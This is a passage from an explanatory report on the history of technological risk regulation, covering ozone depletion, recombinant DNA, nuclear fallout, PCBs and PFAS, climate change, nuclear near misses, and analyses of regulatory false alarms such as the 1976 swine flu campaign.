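| Newfoundland cod | Too late | The fishery closed after the stock had collapsed, and recovery is still incomplete |
| Passenger pigeon | Too late | Extinct since 1914 |
| Carbon dioxide | Not stopped | Emissions have kept rising and much of the warming will last for centuries |
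| Nuclear war | Cannot be placed | Near misses led to some safeguards, but the worst outcome would leave nobody to record it |

Some of these placements are debatable. For example, PCB levels in people have fallen a lot, so someone who cared only about human health might move PCBs up the table.

### Ozone, from hypothesis to treaty

Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) were introduced as a safer refrigerant. Refrigerators in the 1920s used gases such as ammonia and sulphur dioxide, and leaks sometimes killed people. In 1928 Thomas Midgley, the chemist who had developed leaded petrol, helped find a replacement that was neither poisonous nor flammable. Manufacturers later used CFCs in spray cans, foams and air conditioners as well.

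CFCs are so stable that almost nothing in the lower atmosphere destroys them. In 1974 Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland, two chemists in California, worked out what must happen to them instead. The gases drift up to the stratosphere, where ultraviolet light breaks them apart and frees chlorine atoms, which then destroy ozone in two steps:

Cl + O₃ → ClO + O₂

ClO + O → Cl + O₂

The chlorine atom comes out of the second step unchanged and can repeat the reaction, so a single atom can destroy many thousands of ozone molecules. Ozone absorbs much of the ultraviolet light that causes skin cancer.

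Governments acted only in part on the hypothesis that CFCs deplete the ozone layer. The United States banned CFCs in most spray cans from 1978, and Canada, Sweden and Norway took similar steps. World production dipped, then grew again as other uses expanded. Meanwhile, American advisers changed their estimate of the eventual ozone loss from about 7% in 1976 to 16.5% in 1979 and only 2–4% in 1984. Governments could reasonably have thought from the 1984 estimate that the problem was going away.

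In May 1985, three scientists from the British Antarctic Survey reported that springtime ozone above their station at Halley Bay had fallen by about 40% since the 1970s. A NASA satellite had also recorded the loss, but its software marked such low readings as probable errors. Two months earlier, governments had signed a framework convention in Vienna that promised cooperation but set no limits on ozone-depleting chemicals, and the Halley Bay finding gave them a reason to negotiate some.

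Twenty-four countries signed the Montreal Protocol on 16 September 1987 and agreed to halve their use of CFCs by the end of the century. Research aircraft were still collecting the decisive evidence over Antarctica that month, so the negotiators acted before anyone had proved what caused the ozone hole. Agreement was easier because DuPont, the largest CFC producer, expected to make money from substitutes.

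The 1987 cuts were too small to stop chlorine in the stratosphere from rising. However, the Protocol provided for regular scientific reviews, and governments used them to tighten it. In 1990 they agreed to end CFC production and set up a fund to help poorer countries comply. In 1992 they brought the deadline for rich countries forward to 1996. By November 2026 the world had phased out 99.5% of ozone-depleting substances, according to the treaty's Ozone Secretariat.

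### Waiting for the ozone layer to recover

Repairing the ozone layer takes much longer than regulating the gases that damage it, because the gases already emitted stay in the air. CFC-12, one of the most common, lasts about 100 years on average, so the share left t years after emissions stop is roughly e^(−t/100), or 61% after 50 years.

The World Meteorological Organization (WMO), a United Nations agency, and the UN Environment Programme sponsor an official assessment of ozone depletion every four years. The 2022 edition projected that ozone would return to its 1980 level by about 2040 over most of the world, 2045 over the Arctic and 2066 over the Antarctic, according to WMO's *Small and short-lived 2025 ozone hole confirms long-term recovery trend*. The Antarctic date is 92 years after Molina and Rowland's warning. The full text of the next edition, the *Scientific Assessment of Ozone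 Depletion* (2026), is due at the end of the year.

The size of the ozone hole in any one year is a poor guide to progress. The 2025 hole ranked as the fourth or fifth weakest since 1992, according to WMO (2026), but the 2026 hole was the seventh largest in 48 years of monitoring. NOAA (2026), the American agency for weather and oceans, attributes its size to unusually strong polar winds and still expects recovery later this century. A NASA scientist quoted by NOAA estimates that the 2026 hole would have been one to two million square miles larger with the chlorine and bromine levels of 2000. Levels of these chemicals are a steadier measure. Over Antarctica, they have fallen by about a third since 2000, relative to their levels before the hole formed.

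At current rates, leaks of ozone-depleting chemicals that factories use as ingredients for other products could delay recovery over the middle latitudes by about seven years. The treaty exempts this use because negotiators expected production to shrink and only about 0.5% of the chemicals to leak. A study in *Nature Communications* found that the use instead grew by 163% between 2000 and 2024 and that about 3.6% leaks, according to Down To Earth's *Repair delayed* (2026). The article gives the new recovery date as about 2073, much later than the 2040 in the official assessment, so the two probably define recovery differently.

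Monitoring has already exposed one serious breach of the treaty. In 2018 scientists noticed that a banned gas, CFC-11, was declining too slowly, and measurements from stations in South Korea and Japan helped trace much of the extra emissions to eastern China. Emissions then dropped. Large parts of the world have no such stations nearby, and the treaty's members could not agree on how to run new ones when they met in November 2026.

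The substitutes for CFCs have also caused problems. Industry switched first to HCFCs, which do less damage to ozone, and then to HFCs, which do none but are powerful greenhouse gases (International Ozone Commission, *World Ozone Day 2026*, 2026). A 2016 amendment limits HFCs as well, and WMO expects it to avoid up to 0.5°C of warming by 2100.

### How much of the ozone success was luck

Molina and Rowland correctly identified chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) as a threat to the ozone layer, but they did not predict the Antarctic ozone hole. Their theory implied a gradual loss of ozone over much of the world. The models left out the reactions on the surface of cloud particles through which chlorine destroys ozone over Antarctica. Governments that restricted CFC spray cans in 1978 therefore expected milder damage than CFCs went on to cause.

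Some of the preparation was accidental. British scientists had measured ozone at Halley Bay since 1957 as part of general research unrelated to CFCs. Chemists were studying the stratosphere in the early 1970s partly because of a dispute over supersonic airliners and their exhaust.

The greatest piece of luck was probably that industry had mainly used chlorine in its products rather than bromine. Bromine forms similar compounds, some of which were used in fire extinguishers, but each bromine atom destroys roughly 60 times as much ozone as a chlorine atom. In his Nobel lecture, Paul Crutzen, who shared the 1995 Nobel Prize in Chemistry with Molina and Rowland, said he thought that if industry had used bromine instead, there would have been an ozone hole everywhere and in every season during the 1970s, probably before chemists knew enough to identify the cause.

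Bromine compounds were more expensive, so companies might have sold fewer of them. But even at a tenth of the sales, they would have done about six times the damage, because bromine is about sixty times as destructive to ozone as chlorine. Nobody in 1928 knew that the ozone layer needed protecting, so nobody chose chlorine for that reason.

Luck left time to prevent severe ozone loss, but preventing it still took a treaty, the Montreal Protocol. In 2009 Paul Newman of NASA and his colleagues simulated a world in which production of ozone-depleting chemicals kept growing by 3% a year. In that simulation, two-thirds of the ozone layer was gone by 2065.

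### The pause on recombinant DNA

Recombinant DNA is DNA that scientists have joined from different organisms. In 1971 Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford, planned to put DNA from a monkey virus that causes tumours in rodents into *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. Another biologist telephoned to ask what would happen if the bacteria escaped, and Berg postponed the experiment.

By 1974 the methods for combining DNA from different organisms were easy enough that many laboratories would soon be using them. That July, Paul Berg and ten colleagues published a letter asking scientists everywhere to hold off on certain experiments, such as giving bacteria new genes for toxins or antibiotic resistance. As far as anyone knows, all scientists complied with the request.

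The pause lasted seven months. In February 1975 about 140 scientists, along with some lawyers and journalists, met at the Asilomar conference centre in California. They agreed to resume most of the work under precautions that matched the estimated risk, including the use of bacterial strains too weak to survive outside a laboratory. The US National Institutes of Health turned these precautions into detailed rules in 1976, began to relax them within a few years, and had exempted most experiments by the early 1980s.

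Direct tests were one reason for relaxing the rules. Government researchers put the DNA of a mouse tumour virus into bacteria and gave the bacteria to mice. The mice rarely became infected, and the altered bacteria were far less dangerous than the virus itself. Asilomar belongs in the top row of the table because the precautions came first, but these results suggest that careless laboratories might also have caused no harm.

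The scientists at Asilomar had advantages that later groups may lack. Few laboratories could do the work, most of them relied on public grants, and no company yet had a product to defend. The scientists left biological weapons off the agenda. The Soviet Union later used the new methods in a secret weapons programme, although it had signed the treaty banning such weapons.

### Fallout and the test ban

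In March 1954, in the Castle Bravo test, the United States detonated a hydrogen bomb at Bikini Atoll in the Pacific. Its designers expected about 6 megatons and got 15, because they had assumed that one form of lithium in the bomb would not react. Fallout landed on inhabited islands and on a Japanese fishing boat, and the boat's radio operator died that September.

Elsewhere, the harm was spread too thinly for anyone to see. Fallout from nuclear tests contains strontium-90, which the body stores in bones and teeth much as it does calcium. From 1958, scientists and volunteers in St Louis collected about 300,000 baby teeth and showed that children born later in the 1950s had absorbed more strontium. This shifted the argument about testing from distant explosions to the strontium in milk.

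The United States, the Soviet Union and Britain stopped testing nuclear weapons in late 1958, but the Soviet Union started again in 1961 and the others followed. Negotiations moved quickly after the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962 brought the United States and the Soviet Union close to war. In August 1963 the three governments signed a treaty that banned tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water.

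The Partial Test Ban Treaty succeeded in reducing fallout, and it came about nine years after the Castle Bravo test. The average dose that people received from fallout peaked in 1963 at about 0.11 millisieverts a year, roughly 5% of natural background radiation, and is now about a twentieth of that peak. France and China never joined the treaty and kept testing above ground until 1974 and 1980, respectively.

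The United States and the Soviet Union gave up fairly little by signing the 1963 Partial Test Ban Treaty. Each could detect the other's explosions in the air from far away, so neither had to allow inspectors in. Both could also keep improving their weapons by testing underground, and they carried out more tests after 1963 than before it. The treaty gave parents worried about strontium in milk most of what they wanted, but did much less for people worried about nuclear war.

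### PCBs and PFAS

PCBs are oily liquids that do not burn easily, and electrical companies used them in transformers from about 1930. After several workers who handled related compounds died, a Harvard researcher had shown by 1937 that PCBs damaged the livers of rats. Hardly anyone was checking for PCBs outside the factories. In 1966 the Swedish chemist Sören Jensen was testing wildlife for DDT and kept finding an unknown substance, which turned out to be PCBs. He found it in fish, eagles and his own family's hair.

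Two years later, a leak at a Japanese factory contaminated rice oil with PCBs and poisoned nearly 2,000 people. Sweden restricted the chemicals in the early 1970s, and American production stopped in 1977, forty years after the Harvard experiments. By then, manufacturers had already made most of the PCBs ever produced, a total of a million tonnes or more.

Bans on PCBs reduced the amount in breast milk and in many animals. But PCBs build up as they pass from prey to predator, and the predators at the top of the food chain still carry high levels. A small group of killer whales off western Scotland has produced no known calf in more than 25 years, and PCBs are a likely cause.

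PFAS are a large family of chemicals that repel water and grease. Companies have used them since the 1940s in non-stick pans, fabrics and firefighting foam. The manufacturer 3M was finding them in its workers' blood by the 1970s, and in 1976 independent scientists reported evidence of them in the blood of ordinary donors. In 2000 3M announced that it would stop making PFOS, one of the most widespread PFAS. Levels of PFOS in Americans' blood have since fallen by more than 80%, so the body clears that one compound reasonably well once exposure stops.

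PFAS remain in the wider environment because the bond between carbon and fluorine is one of the strongest in chemistry, and no natural process breaks these compounds down completely on a human timescale. Many manufacturers also switched to other PFAS that last just as long. Refrigerants have gone through four generations of replacement since the poisonous ones used in the 1920s. Some of the newest protect both ozone and the climate, but they break down into trifluoroacetic acid, a long-lived substance that some regulators count as a PFAS.

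Fallout and PFAS both spread around the world, and scientists found both in people's bodies. But only a few governments tested nuclear bombs, and the public could name them. PFAS came from thousands of products whose labels did not mention them, and some companies withheld early evidence of harm.

### Carbon dioxide

Climate change had the earliest warning of any case in the table, but early warning was not enough to prevent harm. The Swedish chemist Svante Arrhenius calculated in 1896 that burning coal could warm the Earth, although he thought this would be pleasant. Continuous measurements of carbon dioxide in the air began in 1958. In 1979 a panel of American scientists estimated that doubling the amount of carbon dioxide would raise temperatures by 1.5 to 4.5°C. The current estimate of 2.5 to 4°C falls within that range.

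Governments signed a framework convention on climate change in 1992, much as they had for ozone, but the binding limits that followed were weaker than those for ozone and did not apply to many countries. Carbon dioxide emissions from fossil fuels have risen by about two-thirds since 1990.

A legal study, *Social Control of Technological Risks*, argues that managing a risk takes both knowledge of the danger and enough legal and political capacity to act on it. It finds that societies have generally done better where the cause of the harm is well understood, even if the technology is new. CFCs and fallout fit this pattern. Scientists have understood the cause for longest in the case of carbon dioxide, so what is lacking there must be the legal and political capacity to act. A handful of companies made CFCs, which were a small part of the economy and had substitutes within a few years. Almost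 everyone burned fossil fuels, and until recently the alternatives cost more.

Describing climate change as "not stopped" also understates the progress so far. Cheap solar power and batteries have made the highest emissions forecasts of the 2000s look unlikely. If emissions fell to zero, further warming would probably more or less stop, but past warming would last for centuries. Each year's emissions therefore add a little permanent damage, and there is no single date after which action is too late.

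### Hunting and fishing with new machines

Extinction is the clearest kind of irreversible harm, and new technology has often caused it by making a familiar activity more efficient. North America had billions of passenger pigeons in the early nineteenth century. People had always hunted them, but professional hunters now learned by telegraph where the birds were nesting, and railways took the hunters there and the meat back to the cities. In 1857 a committee of the Ohio Senate decided that the pigeons were too numerous to need protection. Michigan banned hunting them in 1897, when there were hardly any left. The last one died in Cincinnati Zoo in 1914.

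Blue whales were safe from whalers for centuries because they swim fast and sink when they die. From the 1860s, steam-powered boats and explosive harpoons made it possible to hunt them, and from 1925 factory ships could process whales at sea. Scientists estimate that the number of blue whales around Antarctica fell from about 239,000 before whaling to 360 in the early 1970s. International protection began in the mid-1960s, but Soviet ships ignored it for several years. A few more seasons of whaling might have driven these whales extinct, like the pigeons at the bottom of the table, but by the late 1990s there were around 2,000.

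The Newfoundland cod fishery collapsed, though the species survived. Large freezer trawlers arrived in the 1950s, and the catch peaked at around 800,000 tonnes in 1968. Catches were a misleading guide to how many fish were left, because better equipment let crews keep finding them. Canada closed the fishery in 1992, putting about 30,000 people out of work, and reopened it only in 2024, on a small scale.

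### A case for optimism from 1986

In *Averting Catastrophe*, first published in 1986, the political scientists Morone and Woodhouse (1988) asked why feared catastrophes had not happened, whereas most writers on these subjects ask why societies failed to act. They studied how the United States had handled five threats: toxic chemicals, nuclear power, recombinant DNA, ozone loss and the greenhouse effect. They began by believing that the government had handled them badly.

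They did not think that ordinary trial and error could explain the good record, because some errors affect the whole planet, some are irreversible, and many take years to become apparent. Persuasive evidence of DDT's harm took about 25 years to build up. Americans were also using more than 60,000 commercial chemicals, too many for anyone to monitor closely.

Morone and Woodhouse considered four explanations: the country had been lucky, the damage had yet to appear, officials had dealt with each danger separately and learned nothing general, or the record came from a deliberate process. They found the most support for the last. Regulators limited the possible damage in advance, assumed the worst when they were unsure, tested for hazards, concentrated on the most serious ones, and corrected their mistakes as they went. This mixture of precaution and trial and error was often incomplete and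 not always well executed.

The book came out around the time of the Bhopal chemical leak, Chernobyl and the loss of the space shuttle *Challenger*, and Lowrance's review of it, *And Grappling With Its Risks*, began with those disasters. Morone and Woodhouse called Bhopal the worst civilian technological disaster in history. Bhopal does not count against their thesis because it happened in India, though at an American company's plant.

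Forty years later, their answer holds up well for recombinant DNA and for American nuclear power. The reactor at Three Mile Island had a strong containment building, and people living within fifty miles received an average dose of less than 1% of natural background radiation. Chernobyl, which had no comparable building, arguably supports their answer too. Fukushima showed the limits of such precautions, since its designers had planned for a tsunami less than half as high as the one that came.

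Efforts to protect the ozone layer have gone better than anyone could have promised in 1986. The two threats that have been handled badly, toxic chemicals and carbon dioxide, are the ones whose effects take longest to appear. That delay helps explain why PFAS weren't stopped earlier, but Congress's 1976 chemicals law also let tens of thousands of existing chemicals, including many PFAS, stay on the market without new tests. With carbon dioxide, officials knew about the problem and failed to correct it.

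The thesis also depends on what counts as a catastrophe. The work notes that mesothelioma had increased dramatically, but counts the overall record as good because there was no general cancer epidemic. Someone who viewed asbestos and leaded petrol as the earlier case histories do might say that the United States had already had two catastrophes, which developed slowly enough to be missed.

### Nuclear war and the missing record

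A few technologies could do so much damage the first time they fail that there would be no chance to correct them afterward. *The Great Downside Dilemma For Risky Emerging Technologies* (Baum, 2014) gives the first nuclear test, in July 1945, as a precedent. Some of the physicists had wondered whether the explosion might set fire to the atmosphere. They could not find out by trial and error, so they relied on calculations and correctly concluded that it was impossible. But nine years later, equally capable people misjudged how the lithium in the Castle Bravo bomb would react.

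Political control of nuclear technology came slowly. In 1946 the United States proposed in the Baruch Plan that an international body should own all dangerous nuclear technology. The Soviet Union refused because it saw the plan as an attempt to lock in American dominance. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews work arguing that the non-proliferation treaty of 1968 became possible only once each superpower could destroy the other.

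Since then, most nuclear safeguards have followed accidents and frights.

| Near miss | What followed |
|---|---|
| 1961: a bomber breaks up over North Carolina, and a single switch stops one of its hydrogen bombs from exploding | Much stronger electrical safety devices, in new bombs from the late 1970s |
| 1962: during the Cuban missile crisis, messages between Washington and Moscow take hours | A direct communications link in June 1963 |
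| 1966 and 1968: bombers crash in Spain and Greenland and scatter plutonium | The United States stops keeping armed bombers in the air, 1968 |
| 1979: a training program makes American warning screens show a Soviet attack | A separate site for testing the software |

These lags range from days to more than 15 years, much like those for boilers and aircraft. Each safeguard blocked one route to disaster but left the weapons in place, and each followed a failure that stopped short of nuclear war. The table could never include a war that killed nearly everyone, because nobody would be left to introduce a safeguard or measure the lag.

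This is an extreme form of survivorship bias, the error of studying only the cases that lasted long enough to be observed. Samples of drugs are also censored, but researchers can at least see that some products are still on sale. Historians can describe the extinction of the passenger pigeon because humans survived it, and the collapse of individual societies because other societies continued. Every lag in the historical record comes from a failure that somebody survived, so we cannot use these lags to estimate how quickly people respond to failures that nobody survives.

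Whether survival so far is evidence of safety is harder to say. Suppose the yearly chance of a war that kills everyone is either 0.1% or 2%, and that in 1945 both seemed equally likely. The chance of getting through the 81 years to 2026 is then

(1 − 0.001)⁸¹ ≈ 92% or (1 − 0.02)⁸¹ ≈ 19%

By ordinary reasoning, humanity's survival makes the safer figure much more likely, with odds of 92 to 19, or about 83%. The objection is that anyone able to do this calculation will find that humanity has survived, whichever figure is true, so perhaps the odds should stay even.

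Philosophers disagree about whether people can treat their own survival as evidence, since they could not have observed the alternative. In a common argument that they can, a prisoner faces a firing squad and every shot misses. The prisoner could not have observed the other outcome, but would still be right to suspect that the marksmen missed on purpose. The objection also matters less for nuclear war than for extinction, because most nuclear wars would leave plenty of survivors. So the fact that nobody has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945 is real evidence, though only about 81 years' worth.

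Near misses are better evidence because people survive them and can count them, but governments have hidden many. In September 1983, a Soviet satellite system misidentified sunlight on clouds as American missiles. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, reported the alert as false, though he wasn't sure it was. The public did not hear about it until the 1990s.

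## How often early action proved unnecessary

Petrov was right to distrust the missile alert in 1983. It was a false alarm, and Soviet commanders could have started a nuclear war by acting on it. Because early action can also go wrong, a long list of late safeguards is weak evidence about whether governments should act sooner, unless someone also counts the times they acted against a danger that did not exist.

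Only five of the 34 histories in *Late lessons from early warnings* describe precautionary action, according to the European Environment Agency's *More or less precaution?*, so the collection cannot be used to count how often early action proved unnecessary. The best attempt at such a count started with complaints from people who thought governments had been too cautious.

### The 88 alleged false alarms

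Hansen, Krayer von Krauss and Tickner (2007), in *Categorizing Mistaken False Positives in Regulation of Human and Environmental Health*, looked for regulatory false positives, meaning rules against dangers that turned out not to exist. They searched the literature for phrases such as "health scares" and "over-regulation", and interviewed people from universities, industry, campaign groups and think tanks. They found 88 cases that somebody had called a false alarm. Most came from a few books, including one by the political scientist Aaron Wildavsky, who thought too much caution makes people less safe.

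*The precautionary principle and false alarms*, Hansen and Tickner's chapter in the European Environment Agency's 2013 volume, lists a verdict for each of 88 cases. A case counted as a false alarm if a regulator had taken some real measure, such as a ban or a warning label, and later evidence showed with "high confidence" that the suspected danger was absent. High confidence meant at least 67%, on a scale that climate scientists use. Only four of the cases met both conditions.

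| Verdict | Cases | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Real danger | 28 | Acid rain, which damaged mountain forests in the eastern United States |
| Unresolved | 32 | Mobile phones and brain tumours |
| No government rule | 11 | The measles, mumps and rubella (MMR) vaccine and autism |
| Critics looked at only part of the danger | 7 | Nuclear power |
| One danger traded against another | 6 | Nitrites in bacon, which can form carcinogens but prevent botulism |
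| Regulatory false positive | 4 | Saccharin |

Some of the accusations have aged badly. PCBs, ozone loss and global warming are all among the 88.

The United States required a warning label on saccharin, an artificial sweetener, from 1977 because it gave rats bladder cancer. Scientists later concluded that it does this through a mechanism peculiar to rats, and Congress dropped the label in 2000. In 1968, American regulators withdrew their permission for bacon treated with radiation to kill bacteria, after studies in which animals fed irradiated food had fewer surviving offspring. A World Health Organization review found food irradiation safe in 1981, and approvals resumed two years later. After Southern corn leaf blight, a fungal disease, destroyed about 15% of the American corn crop in 1970, the government arranged for extra planting in 1971. The blight did much less damage that year, probably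 because of the weather. A fourth case is the swine flu vaccination campaign of 1976.

Corn blight and swine flu fit the definition poorly. In both cases, the government prepared for a natural hazard and its forecast was wrong, but no regulator restricted a suspect product. Excluding them leaves only two false alarms about a technology.

Hansen and Tickner conclude that fear of false positives is no reason to avoid precaution, partly because governments can catch a needless rule quickly. Their own cases don't really support the claim about speed. The swine flu campaign ended within a year, but food irradiation went about 15 years without new approvals, and saccharin carried a warning label for 23 years. Needless rules can last as long as many delays in removing dangerous drugs.

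The figure of four in 88 measures how often the critics' accusations held up. Estimating how often precautionary rules are mistaken would require a list of all such rules, because a needless rule on an obscure chemical may never have drawn a complaint. Researchers may not have studied the chemical again either, since a ban removes much of the reason to do so. People harmed by a product that stays on sale eventually provide evidence of its danger, but withdrawing a harmless product produces very little evidence that it was safe. Proof of harmlessness is rare in any case. Hansen and Tickner note that the World Health Organization's cancer agency had listed only one substance as probably not carcinogenic.

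### Cox's objection and a looser count

The risk analyst Cox (2007), in *Regulatory False Positives*, called the count an excellent idea but thought that it labelled many uncertain risks as real. For example, regulators' deliberately pessimistic assumptions were treated as measurements, and statistical associations as known causes. For dioxin, an assumption about how much contaminated soil children swallow counted as evidence that the danger was real. Cox suggested that such criteria could explain why so few false positives turned up.

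Hansen and colleagues published a reply the same year. In the 2013 chapter, Hansen and Tickner accept that other researchers might classify some cases differently, and say they made their reasoning as open as possible so that others could repeat the exercise. They still stand by their main result, that most of the alleged false alarms were not false alarms.

If Cox is right, some cases should move from "real" to "unresolved", and the four false positives would then be a larger share of the settled cases. According to the published verdicts, 28 dangers were real and four were not, so one in eight was false. If half of the 28 are actually unresolved, the share rises to four in 18, or more than one in five.

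Changing the definition makes a bigger difference. Hansen and Tickner acknowledge that some analysts would include cases in which an agency only made a statement or opened an investigation and frightened people into needless action. Adding all 11 unregulated alarms would raise the count from four to 15. Also adding the partial dangers and the trade-offs would raise it to 28, equal to the number of real dangers. That total is certainly too high, because the unregulated group includes the Dalkon Shield, a contraceptive device that injured thousands of women.

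But some false alarms that led to no regulation still did harm. The manufacturer of Bendectin, an American drug for morning sickness, withdrew it in 1983 because of lawsuits over birth defects. Large studies found no such effect, and in 2013 regulators approved the same combination of ingredients again. British parents who feared the MMR vaccine stopped having their children vaccinated, although the government kept recommending it, and measles came back. The review leaves out both cases because neither involved a rule, which makes sense in a study of regulators but understates the harm false alarms do.

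The 32 unresolved cases are not evidence that the products were safe or that the precautions were needed. Later assessments of some of these cases reached opposite conclusions about harm. A 2024 review for the World Health Organization found no link between mobile phones and brain cancer, but in 2023 the organization's cancer agency classified PFOA, a PFAS chemical long used to make Teflon, as a cause of cancer. The link between BSE and human disease is also on the unresolved list, although the Agency's own case history treats it as a danger that Britain recognised too late.

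### The swine flu vaccinations of 1976

In January 1976 many recruits at Fort Dix, an army base in New Jersey, caught respiratory infections. One refused to go to hospital, went on an overnight hike and died. The senior army doctor sent samples to a laboratory to settle a bet with the state's chief epidemiologist, who had wagered that the base had an influenza epidemic. On 12 February the Center for Disease Control (CDC) reported that four recruits, including the one who died, had swine flu. Blood tests later showed that the virus had infected more than 200 recruits. Experts blamed a virus of this type for the 1918 pandemic, which killed about 500,000 Americans, according to *The Swine Flu Affair*, a study by Neustadt and Fineberg that the government commissioned afterwards.

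Flu experts also worried because nobody under 50 had antibodies to the virus. New strains had caused pandemics in 1957 and 1968, and according to a popular theory, a pandemic came every 11 years. This time the experts had found the strain early enough to make a vaccine before the next flu season, but they had to hurry. Manufacturers grew the vaccine in eggs and had just finished that year's supply, after which they normally slaughtered the roosters that fertilised the eggs.

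David Sencer, the director of the CDC, recommended buying enough vaccine for the whole country. *Reflections on the 1976 Swine Flu Vaccination Program* (Sencer and Millar, 2006) quotes his memo, in which he wrote that the government "can tolerate unnecessary health expenditures better than unnecessary death and illness". One of his advisers suggested storing the vaccine until the virus appeared somewhere else, but Sencer thought this would take too long, because in 1957 the flu had arrived before most people could get their shots. President Ford announced the campaign on 24 March, and Congress provided $135 million.

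The evidence for a pandemic soon looked weaker. British researchers gave the virus to six volunteers, and only four developed symptoms, all minor. Winter in the Southern Hemisphere passed without an outbreak. The campaign continued, though it stalled when manufacturers refused to release the vaccine unless the government took over their legal liability. Congress agreed in August, after a mysterious illness killed people who had attended a convention in Philadelphia. The illness turned out to be Legionnaires' disease, which is unrelated to flu.

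Vaccinations began on 1 October. Within two weeks, three elderly people had died after getting their shots at the same Pittsburgh clinic, and nine states suspended the programme. The deaths were a coincidence. Donald Millar, who ran the campaign, pointed out that among 100,000 Americans in their early seventies, ten to twelve die each day.

The real side effect appeared in November, when a doctor in Minnesota who had just heard of a possible link reported a vaccinated patient with Guillain-Barré syndrome, a paralysis that usually passes but is sometimes fatal. A state official phoned the CDC, but the physician there was not interested in a single case. Within a week the official had three more, one of them fatal, and other states were finding cases too. The government stopped the vaccination campaign on 16 December, after more than 40 million people had received the vaccine. That autumn,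 investigators had found one case of swine flu in the country that they could not trace directly to pigs.

*Guillain-Barre syndrome following vaccination in the National Influenza Immunization Program* (1979) counts 532 recently vaccinated people who developed the syndrome. Some would have become ill anyway, and the study estimates just under one extra case per 100,000 vaccinations, or roughly 400 in all. An early estimate put the risk of death at one in two million, which implies about 20 deaths. The CDC reported spending about $103 million, according to Ahart's *The Swine Flu Program* (1977), and the government later paid another $83 million in compensation. *Questions on the Swine Flu Program* (1977) adds that cost overruns took money from school immunisation and venereal disease control, though nobody could measure the effects.

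The US stopped its unnecessary 1976 swine flu vaccination campaign about four weeks after the CDC received the first report of harm, compared with a median of one to two years for withdrawing drugs linked to deaths. The CDC was already watching for side effects, and because swine flu wasn't spreading, the vaccine had no benefit to outweigh even a very small risk.

Whether the original decision was a mistake is harder to say. Krause (2006), in *The Swine Flu Episode and the Fog of Epidemics*, reports a later estimate that each infected person would have infected 1.1 to 1.2 others, too few for a major epidemic. That is less reassuring than it sounds. In the simplest model of an epidemic, the share z of a population without immunity that eventually catches the virus satisfies

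z = 1 − e^(−Rz)

where R is the number of people each case infects at the start. An R of 1.1 gives 18% and an R of 1.2 gives 31%. But if the estimate reflects the spread at Fort Dix, where recruits slept in crowded barracks, R was probably lower elsewhere, perhaps below one.

The campaign looks reasonable compared with doing nothing, even now that the vaccine's harms are known. The 1968 pandemic killed about 33,000 Americans. If vaccination would have prevented half the deaths in a similar pandemic, or 16,500, the expected number of lives saved would have exceeded the 20 deaths from the vaccine whenever the chance of a pandemic was above 20/16,500, or about one in 800. Most of the experts thought the chance was far higher.

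The 1976 vaccination campaign looks much worse than only making and storing the vaccine. Neustadt and Fineberg argue in *Reflections*, their final chapter, that only the decision to manufacture was urgent. The government could have waited for a second outbreak before vaccinating anyone, and some sceptical officials told them that vaccinations could have been planned and completed within two months of such an outbreak. Sencer and Millar reply that health officials feared the flu would spread faster than any vaccination effort. Nobody can test whether it would have, but in 1976 waiting would have avoided nearly all the injuries and still left the country with a vaccine.

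In 2009 a new flu virus of the same type did spread, and the United States again ran a mass vaccination campaign. The pandemic killed 12,470 Americans, while the vaccine caused about 1.6 extra cases of Guillain-Barré syndrome per million people, according to Medical Xpress (2013). The 1976 rate was about six times as high.

Officials could get into trouble for acting unnecessarily or for delaying. Sencer lost his job in February 1977. Krause, who had supported the campaign as director of the National Institute of Allergy and Infectious Diseases, faced criticism for overreacting to swine flu and, a few years later, for dithering over AIDS.

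### Useful drugs that came late

The 88 cases mostly concern particular hazards, so they leave out the harm from caution built into procedures. If a regulator takes an extra year to approve a good drug, some patients die of their disease in the meantime, and their death certificates don't record the delay.

In 1992 Congress let the US Food and Drug Administration charge drug companies fees, which paid for more reviewers and faster decisions. In *Assessing the Safety and Efficacy of the FDA* (2005), Philipson, Berndt and colleagues estimated that quicker access to drugs had saved the equivalent of 180,000 to 310,000 years of life. They estimated that at most 56,000 years were lost to drugs that companies submitted under the new system and later withdrew for safety reasons. They call this figure an extreme upper bound, because it attributes every withdrawal to the fees and assumes that the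 withdrawn drugs helped nobody.

The estimated gain is less certain than it looks, because it is calculated from drug sales rather than from patients' survival. In a later version, Philipson and colleagues value the gain at $14–31 billion and convert it into 140,000 to 310,000 life-years, or $100,000 per life-year. But $7–11 billion of the gain went to producers. At the same rate, the patients' share is 70,000 to 200,000 life-years. This still exceeds the estimated loss, although that estimate omits injuries from drugs that stayed on the market.

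Faster reviews may also have been less careful. In 2008 the political scientist Daniel Carpenter and colleagues reported that drugs approved just before a deadline were more likely to have safety problems later, though the agency disputed their data. The estimate compares quicker reviews with slower ones, so it cannot show that Americans would be better off without reviews. Kelsey's requests for more data on thalidomide would have been a harmful delay if the drug had been safe.

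### Coal smoke and closed reactors

Some critics of precaution argue that fear of nuclear accidents kept countries burning coal, which kills people through air pollution. Hansen and Tickner disagree that this happened in the United States. By late 1975, more than three years before Three Mile Island, utilities had deferred 122 of 191 planned reactors and cancelled nine. Inflation had made borrowing expensive, and demand for electricity was growing more slowly than they had expected. This is good evidence that the accident did not start the decline in reactor building. Caution may still have contributed, because safety rules were one of the things that made reactors expensive to build.

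The effect is easier to see where governments closed reactors that were already running. In 2019 the economists Stephen Jarvis, Olivier Deschenes and Akshaya Jha estimated that Germany's closures after Fukushima caused about 1,100 extra deaths a year, mainly because coal plants replaced much of the lost power. Matthew Neidell, Shinsuke Uchida and Marcella Veronesi estimated that higher electricity prices after Japan's closures led people to heat their homes less, and that about 1,280 people died of cold as a result between 2011 and 2014.

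Both estimates depend on what would have happened otherwise. Germany had first legislated to phase out nuclear power in 2002, so Fukushima affected when its reactors would close more than whether they would. The government could also have closed coal plants first, so the deaths resulted partly from keeping those plants open. In Japan, high world fuel prices accounted for some of the rise in electricity bills.

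Closing reactors also removes the risk of an accident, which these death tolls leave out. The World Health Organization has estimated that Chernobyl may eventually kill about 4,000 of the people who received the most radiation, and some estimates for all of Europe reach 60,000. If the German closures cause 1,100 pollution deaths a year, then to save lives overall they would have to prevent an accident that kills 4,000 people every four years, or one that kills 60,000 every 55 years. The world's several hundred reactors have had one accident on Chernobyl's scale in about 70 years, and Germany had only 17 reactors. Unless the pollution estimate is far too high, the closures probably caused more deaths than they prevented. They would still not count as a regulatory false positive, because the danger of a meltdown was real.

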